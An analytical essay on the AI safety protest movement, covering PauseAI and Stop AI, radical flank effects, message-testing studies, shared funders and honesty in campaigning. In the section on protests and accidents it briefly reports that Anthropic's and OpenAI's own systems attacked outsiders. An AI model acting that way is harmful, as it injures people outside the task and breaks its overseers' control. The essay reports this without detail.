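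Trazzi's group had one demand, which was also close to something a company head had already accepted. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) quotes it as a public promise to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". In January 2026, an interviewer had asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a collective pause, and he replied, "I think so." This wasn't a formal promise, and the protesters had good reason to want one. But Trazzi's crowd still chanted expletives about Altman and Amodei in July, so the group sounded much more radical than its demand.

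### Who is radical now?

In the 2000s, talking about extinction marked someone as a radical to AI researchers, but it no longer does. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. But it shows that the claim had become respectable enough to include.

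Tactics now distinguish the groups better than claims do, at least for people who follow the subject. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two rallies. Both crowds thought that AI might escape human control, but only the second broke the law. Former researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI spoke at the first, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he was worried about AI's direction and has testified to Congress. At noon Stop AI took over and sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested four people.

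The line between activists and scientists is blurred. KTVU's account of the Stop AI protest quotes Katja Grace of Berkeley, presumably the same Katja Grace who leads the AI Impacts surveys. KTVU doesn't say that she joined the blockade, but critics who already think those surveys promote a cause will probably not care much whether she did.

The answer also depends on who is judging. Stop AI sees Amodei as racing to build the technology he warns about. An AI researcher would probably consider Amodei's essay mainstream, but not Stop AI. President Trump said in late September 2026 that he wanted AI companies to police themselves, even though some of them were asking for federal rules. Compared with that position, a binding law that doesn't include a pause looks fairly demanding. The company heads have therefore become moderates in a movement where some members don't want them, and an official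 might still find them too radical.

An idea that a few people defended on a blog in 2008 ended up in a company's filing to investors. Most of the shift towards that position came in bursts after new models or accidents, which counts against reading it as the subculture's long-delayed success at widening what people can discuss. Widening would have made the position familiar through repetition. The company heads' statements don't settle the question, since Amodei and his colleagues have known the subculture's arguments for about a decade and didn't need protesters to tell them about extinction, though protesters may have made it more awkward to say nothing.

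### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured a radical flank effect for AI, though researchers have done so for animal rights and climate groups. Research on AI so far has studied messages and has not included protesters.

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial of this kind in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants spent time reading about one of 11 harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives these scores:

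| Harm | Score for mobilising people |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the scale is probably relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act, but the low ranking still matters. People acted when they felt angry, when the harm was happening now and when they were concerned for someone else. Anxiety and fatalism didn't help. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as stated intentions.

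Reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Perhaps they found it easier to imagine how a weapon would kill them. Transformer also reports that, in the same organisation's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that existential risk did worst. Unlike in the British trial, jobs were among the best topics. They suggest three reasons why extinction is a weak message: people push away thoughts of their own death, they find exponential change hard to grasp, and a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue.

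These results suggest that it would be hard to build a mass movement on the subculture's central claim, but a small movement doesn't need to persuade the average voter. PauseAI needs a few hundred committed people from a population of tens of millions. People who volunteer after hearing a warning about extinction are unlikely to resemble the typical trial participant.

The public, too, may want regulation without believing in extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six proposed interventions, such as federal testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Engagious is a consultancy testing messages for a campaign, so its results deserve some caution. If they are right, convincing people of the extinction risk matters less for ordinary legislation than both the subculture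 and its critics have assumed. It would matter much more for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban makes little sense to anyone who doubts the danger.

Trends in opinion are hard to interpret. A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction were becoming more common. This seems to conflict with the high level of worry in YouGov's American poll of October 2025, but the two surveys asked different questions. The evidence is better on whether such warnings distract people from present harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate problems.

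### Protest or accidents?

Any gain by the protest groups after July 2026 could be a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the other accidents that came to light that summer. *Go Mobilize*, an earlier study of protests against genetically modified food, noted that a few trigger events had rapidly changed European opinion on modified crops. It named whether AI would have such events as a key uncertainty.

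PauseAI reports that its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, which implies around 50 a week before. In the week that Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit and warned of the end of the world, there were 681. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have brought in some of the new volunteers, but a jump that large probably owes more to Coxon than to the protests. His credentials may also have mattered more than the accidents did, since sign-ups rose by only about 50 a week after the Hugging Face incident.

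Attendance at marches followed a different pattern. The movement's largest march in San Francisco came before the news that is said to have created the movement. Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people there in March 2026 and about 400 on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported only dozens at the march on 17 September, which came after the incidents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday morning, which could explain much of the fall.

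Something else must have brought people out by then, and jobs are an obvious candidate. Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) describes Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job soon after his employer began using AI tools. He said he worried more about civilisation than about employment, but losing his job had already given him reason to be angry. The London march in February peaked at about 300 people, up from a few dozen at a previous PauseAI protest in the city, partly because it drew people with other concerns. Many demonstrators talked about data centres, water and stolen artwork.

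Public wariness of AI did not begin with the accidents either. In a June 2026 poll of 2,055 British adults, 42% said they deliberately limited their AI use, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*).

By October there was a nationwide protest. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), it called on Congress for regulation as well as a freeze. The protesters may not be why the companies changed their tone. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just discovered that their own systems had attacked outsiders, which seems reason enough for a company head to want a slower pace. The hunger strikes of 2025, which came before any such discovery, got no response.

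Protesters probably did influence where worried people went. When Miller handed out leaflets at Brixton tube station that autumn, people came up to talk to him every few minutes, mostly about schools and sloppy office work, and he called it the easiest leafleting his group had ever done. The accidents and the resignation had made people worried, but PauseAI already had branches in 17 countries that they could join.

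## Should the two sides plan their roles and keep their distance?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether they should want a popular movement. Supporters want campaigners, scientists and policy experts to do different jobs for the same cause. Opponents think that campaigners would embarrass the experts and that the two groups are too closely connected for either to disown the other convincingly. Planning roles and keeping a distance are separate choices. American pacifists planned SANE and the Committee for Non-Violent Action at the same meeting, then ran them as separate groups.

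### The case for dividing the work

Holly Elmore argued for public advocacy in 2023, and her case had roughly three premises:

- People in AI safety had put nearly all their effort into an "inside game" with companies and governments, partly because the public used to find the subject too strange.
- After ChatGPT, the public was ready to listen, and polls showed majorities in favour of slowing AI down.
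- Inside and outside pressure work better together than either does alone.

For the third premise, Elmore drew on animal advocacy, her previous cause. When the meat company Tyson Foods invested in a start-up, the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated the investment while another group, the Humane League, was attacking Tyson on social media. More radical activists also broke into factory farms at night to film the animals. Elmore thought companies agreed to milder reforms because the alternative was worse. She also expected the demand for a pause to make other safety rules look moderate.

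The animal example works only if the company has something to fear. Film from inside a farm can drive away a meat producer's customers, whereas a lawful march by a few hundred people does an AI company very little harm. Elmore also said that animal advocates seldom worry about radicals damaging everyone else's reputation, but Munro's study of the British media suggests that they have reason to worry.

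By June 2025 Elmore was blaming effective altruists' reluctance on their self-image, writing in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2025) that they "see themselves as technocracy elite, not as humble grassroots organizers". That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer their objections.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes (2026) start from the case of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. Experts can persuade a politician like her that the risk is real, but they can't supply voters who will remember how she acted. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI to do that. They place PauseAI within a set of four roles described by the activist Bill Moyer, who thought movements stall when one role is missing.

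| Role | Task | Who fills it, in their account |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Treats concern as normal and helps others understand it | The informed public, science communicators, and experts such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell |
| Change agent | Organises citizens into a visible constituency | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs officials and drafts policy | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

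Da Rui and Fournes class MIRI, once the centre of the strange subculture, as a reformer. PauseAI runs protests but doesn't consider itself a rebel, and da Rui and Fournes are wary of the groups they do class as rebels. Their plan therefore divides the labour but also keeps some distance from those groups.

The best reply to Fournes and da Rui's premise about politicians came from a commenter at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, who pointed out that the US government had recently banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public demand. Fournes conceded that officials sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that when one executive acts overnight, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. He and da Rui were also asking for donations, so they had a reason to make PauseAI sound indispensable.

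The same commenter gave a small example of the division of labour working. PauseAI France had publicly challenged the claims of Luc Julia, a prominent French sceptic about AI risk, something an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult to do.

Social Change Lab recommends varied tactics toward one goal. Its researcher Cathy Rogers told Transformer that climate groups can behave very differently and still form one movement because they all want to slow and reverse warming. According to *Where is the AI safety movement?* in Waging Nonviolence, the Lab wants AI campaigners to link Hollywood strikes, wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms and insiders' warnings of extinction.

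But these people may not have a goal in common. A contract that protects screenwriters could satisfy them completely and do nothing about superintelligence. Rogers herself wondered whether the groups could ever agree on one aim. Olzak and Ryo's finding that varied tactics helped the civil rights movement gives the Lab some support, but the organisations they studied had much more in common than screenwriters and alignment researchers do.

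### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He first argues that it would drift away from safety. A movement needs a simple demand that lasts, but useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does. For example, he thinks a pause at the level of GPT-4 would be unworkable today. AI safety campaigners also have no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Members would then pursue whatever concerns had brought them in, such as fear for their jobs or dislike of technology companies.

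Leicht seems to be right about the members. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He said the group still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists.

Da Rui and Fournes reply that a precise demand makes a movement harder to capture. Their national branches must accept a common charter, and the global organisation can withdraw a branch's right to use the name. But it has no control over PauseAI US, a separate organisation with different leaders, so the safeguards are weakest in the country where most of the leading AI companies are. One commenter thought the public would never tell the two organisations apart while their names were so similar. Another refused to fund either, because of what he considered Elmore's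 personal attacks on others in AI safety.

If large numbers of people are going to protest about AI anyway, PauseAI, which is focused on extinction and committed to acting legally, might be better than whatever would replace it. Leicht's argument is stronger against creating a movement where none would have existed.

Leicht's second argument is that creating a movement would discredit the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they voted this way because they believed the opposition to the moratorium was genuine, with figures such as Steve Bannon speaking for it. If safety donors had built that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as artificial.

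Some of the movement's supporters answer that votes count no matter who organised the voters. Leicht responds that politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of others think, and that activists recruited by a donor are weaker evidence of this. That seems right, though it applies less to people who were already worried and only needed a group to join.

### Can groups with the same funders look separate?

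In his third argument, Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates if people see the two as clearly distinct, but he thinks this is very unlikely when the same funders support both. He reports that senior US officials already watch where safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can link to the field's major funders, but he doesn't name the officials.

In Gupta's game, moderates gain from distancing themselves from radicals only if it makes the target more likely to concede. For that, the target has to be able to tell the groups apart and believe that a deal with the moderates won't strengthen the radicals. This can still work when the groups share a funder, but a target that knows about the funder will find it harder to believe that the radicals won't benefit. A hostile official may have staff to look up grants, which most voters will never do.

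Some links between the two sides are public. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the scientists' calls for a pause and a ban, is also PauseAI's largest single funder. A single grant is enough for a critic to connect the two, even though the sums are small. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, while Fournes puts the Institute's spending in 2024 alone at $17 million.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on the academic side, may have kept its distance. A commenter on Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) wrote that it had explicitly limited its support for MIRI to a third of the full amount for the sake of appearances. The commenter had also heard rumours that it avoided funding AI advocacy to stay on good terms with AI companies. This is one person's account and partly hearsay, but if it is accurate, Open Philanthropy was practising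 dissociation long before Leicht recommended it.

Scientists have made different choices about how close to stay to activists. Stuart Russell gave the main speech at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026. Fournes says Bengio deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect his position in the middle. So Leicht is right that the groups are entangled but wrong that they have to be, because a scientist can decline an invitation to speak and a foundation can stop funding one side.

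Moderates gain most from keeping their distance from radicals when their target is strong enough to refuse everyone. A White House committed to self-regulation looks like such a target. The senators who voted on the moratorium were probably a weaker one, because they feared their voters, so moderates had less to gain from keeping their distance.

Gupta's game also gives moderates no reason to want the radicals gone. If every foundation followed Leicht's advice, Stop AI could still block doorways, and PauseAI, which forbids illegal protest, would have less money to offer worried people an alternative.

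### What the work does to a person's thinking

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more personal reason for preferring moderate work. He calls people "moderate" if, like him, they look for cheap safety measures and try to persuade AI companies to adopt them, and "radical" if they campaign for costly restrictions.

Shlegeris attributes the difference between moderates and radicals to their audiences. He talks mostly to company staff, who know a lot about AI and can spot a bluff or attack a weak step in his argument. He also expects to learn from them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win. He thinks this rewards confidence and slogans and makes many radicals careless. He doesn't claim that this makes the moderates' strategy right, and he says he is excited about many radical projects.

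Several people replied that moderates face pressures of their own:

- Yudkowsky wrote that people at Open Philanthropy had reached badly wrong conclusions because they preferred moderate-sounding ones. He pointed to a forecast that put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Other commenters corrected one of his examples, which he accepted, and noted that Shlegeris was defending moderate work rather than moderate beliefs.
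- One commenter thought friendship was the bigger danger. The more time someone spends with company staff, the harder it becomes to believe that they are doing harm. One reply was that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who generally aren't doing bad things.
- Another pointed out that most of the advantages apply even more to physicists. Moderates may think more clearly only because they have chosen easier questions.

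A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning said the description of radicals didn't match his experience. One of the group's campaigns was about specific safety-testing commitments that the group said Google DeepMind had broken, and the campaigners had thought about how the company's staff would feel. Sixty policymakers signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis. Campaigns like this require people to get the details right. But the volunteer admitted that he struggled to have a real two-way conversation with people at the leading companies.

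That admission supports a modest version of Shlegeris's argument. Activists can know the facts, but their work gives them fewer chances to hear from someone who knows more. They could ask well-informed opponents to criticise their claims before publishing them. Moderates could ask someone with no friends at AI companies to check theirs.

### Is a deliberate radical flank honest?

Radical flank effects give campaigners a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an activist thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but says 90% so that a professor who says 10% will sound calm. The audience thinks both estimates are sincere, but the activist's is not. This deceives the audience even if the professor is right. It could also hurt the professor if people found out, especially if the two had the same funder.

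Exaggerated demands are less clearly dishonest than exaggerated predictions. A union that asks for a 10% pay rise and expects 5% isn't deceiving an employer who knows how bargaining works. Da Rui and Fournes say openly that a pause is a means to an end, and that they would back a better one if it emerged. But people don't expect a stated probability to be a bargaining position. Since the case for worrying about AI relies heavily on predictions, its supporters have less room for tactical exaggeration than a union does.

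Radicals who sincerely state their views aren't deceiving anybody, even if they know that doing so may make moderates look reasonable. The PauseAI volunteer who answered Shlegeris thought that radicals make an audience more open to persuasion by moderates. He said that he stated his real position and that this effect wasn't why he campaigned, but it made him worry less about doing harm if he was wrong.

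Funders are a harder case, because a foundation could pay a sincere radical mainly for the radical's effect on its other grantees. Nobody would have said anything false, but the audience might think the groups were independent. Publishing the grants would largely solve this, though it would also show critics the link that worries Leicht. Instead of a broad movement, he proposes narrower groups for young people, workers or artists, which would need the same openness. He thinks these groups would be less likely to taint safety organisations because people wouldn't see them as mainly about safety. That is fine if the groups really represent young people or artists, but misleading if a safety donor sets their agenda without saying so.

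Moderates who soften their views can also be accused of deception. A scientist who wants a pause can honestly support a transparency law because it might pass, as long as she doesn't say the law would be enough. But if she thinks the risk is 30% and says 3% to sound reasonable, she is misleading people, just as an activist does by exaggerating the risk.

Silence is harder to judge. Shlegeris says he can share most of his "spicy" opinions privately with the people who need to hear them. According to *The invisible side of AI governance*, 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, including memos for a single policymaker. Private advice is normal, and the officials who receive it may hear a franker view than the public does. But if many worried experts speak frankly only in private, everyone else will conclude that experts are fairly calm.

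Groups with radical aims soften their message too. PauseAI ran a campaign in 2026 that used fears about jobs to start conversations about extinction. One attendee at the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned extinction at all. Da Rui and Fournes had written that people worried about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly after the march, but the same attendee remembered only tables of people listing their concerns. Starting with jobs is honest if the group cares about them and says what else it wants. Claiming a conversion that didn't happen is a plain error that an informed audience might have caught.

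### What the advice depends on

Elmore, like da Rui and Fournes, mostly has elected politicians in mind, who need to know that voters care. Shlegeris is thinking of company staff, who respond better to a good technical argument than to a crowd. Leicht is most worried about officials who look for reasons to dismiss the whole field. These audiences also need different messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against leading with extinction when talking to the public, but credits a three-person team at ControlAI with using it to win public backing for safety measures from more than 100 British parliamentarians.

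Polarisation would change the advice for everyone. In 2023, Elmore's nightmare was that Donald Trump would adopt the phrase "Pause AI" and his opponents would turn against it overnight. She thought AI would become a party issue with or without her. *The current AI strategic landscape* argues that this is already happening and suggests ways to interest right-wing voters, though its author, a veteran campaigner, refuses to pretend to be a conservative. If AI does divide the parties, moderates will have more reason to dissociate from radicals and less chance of being believed. The energy secretary tied Labour to Just Stop Oil even though Labour had disowned the group. The moratorium vote suggests that opposition to the AI industry could still cross party lines in 2025, which made a broad movement less risky then than it would be in a partisan fight.

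Most of the case for deliberately dividing roles also assumes lawful, non-violent tactics. Da Rui and Fournes say that being associated with violence is catastrophic for a group that doesn't act quickly, and they promise to disown anyone who advocates violence. That promise may become harder to rely on as the movement grows. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that some people outside AI safety celebrated the firebombing of Sam Altman's house, while insiders condemned it. PauseAI can expel members who break its rules, but it says the man accused of the attack was never a member.
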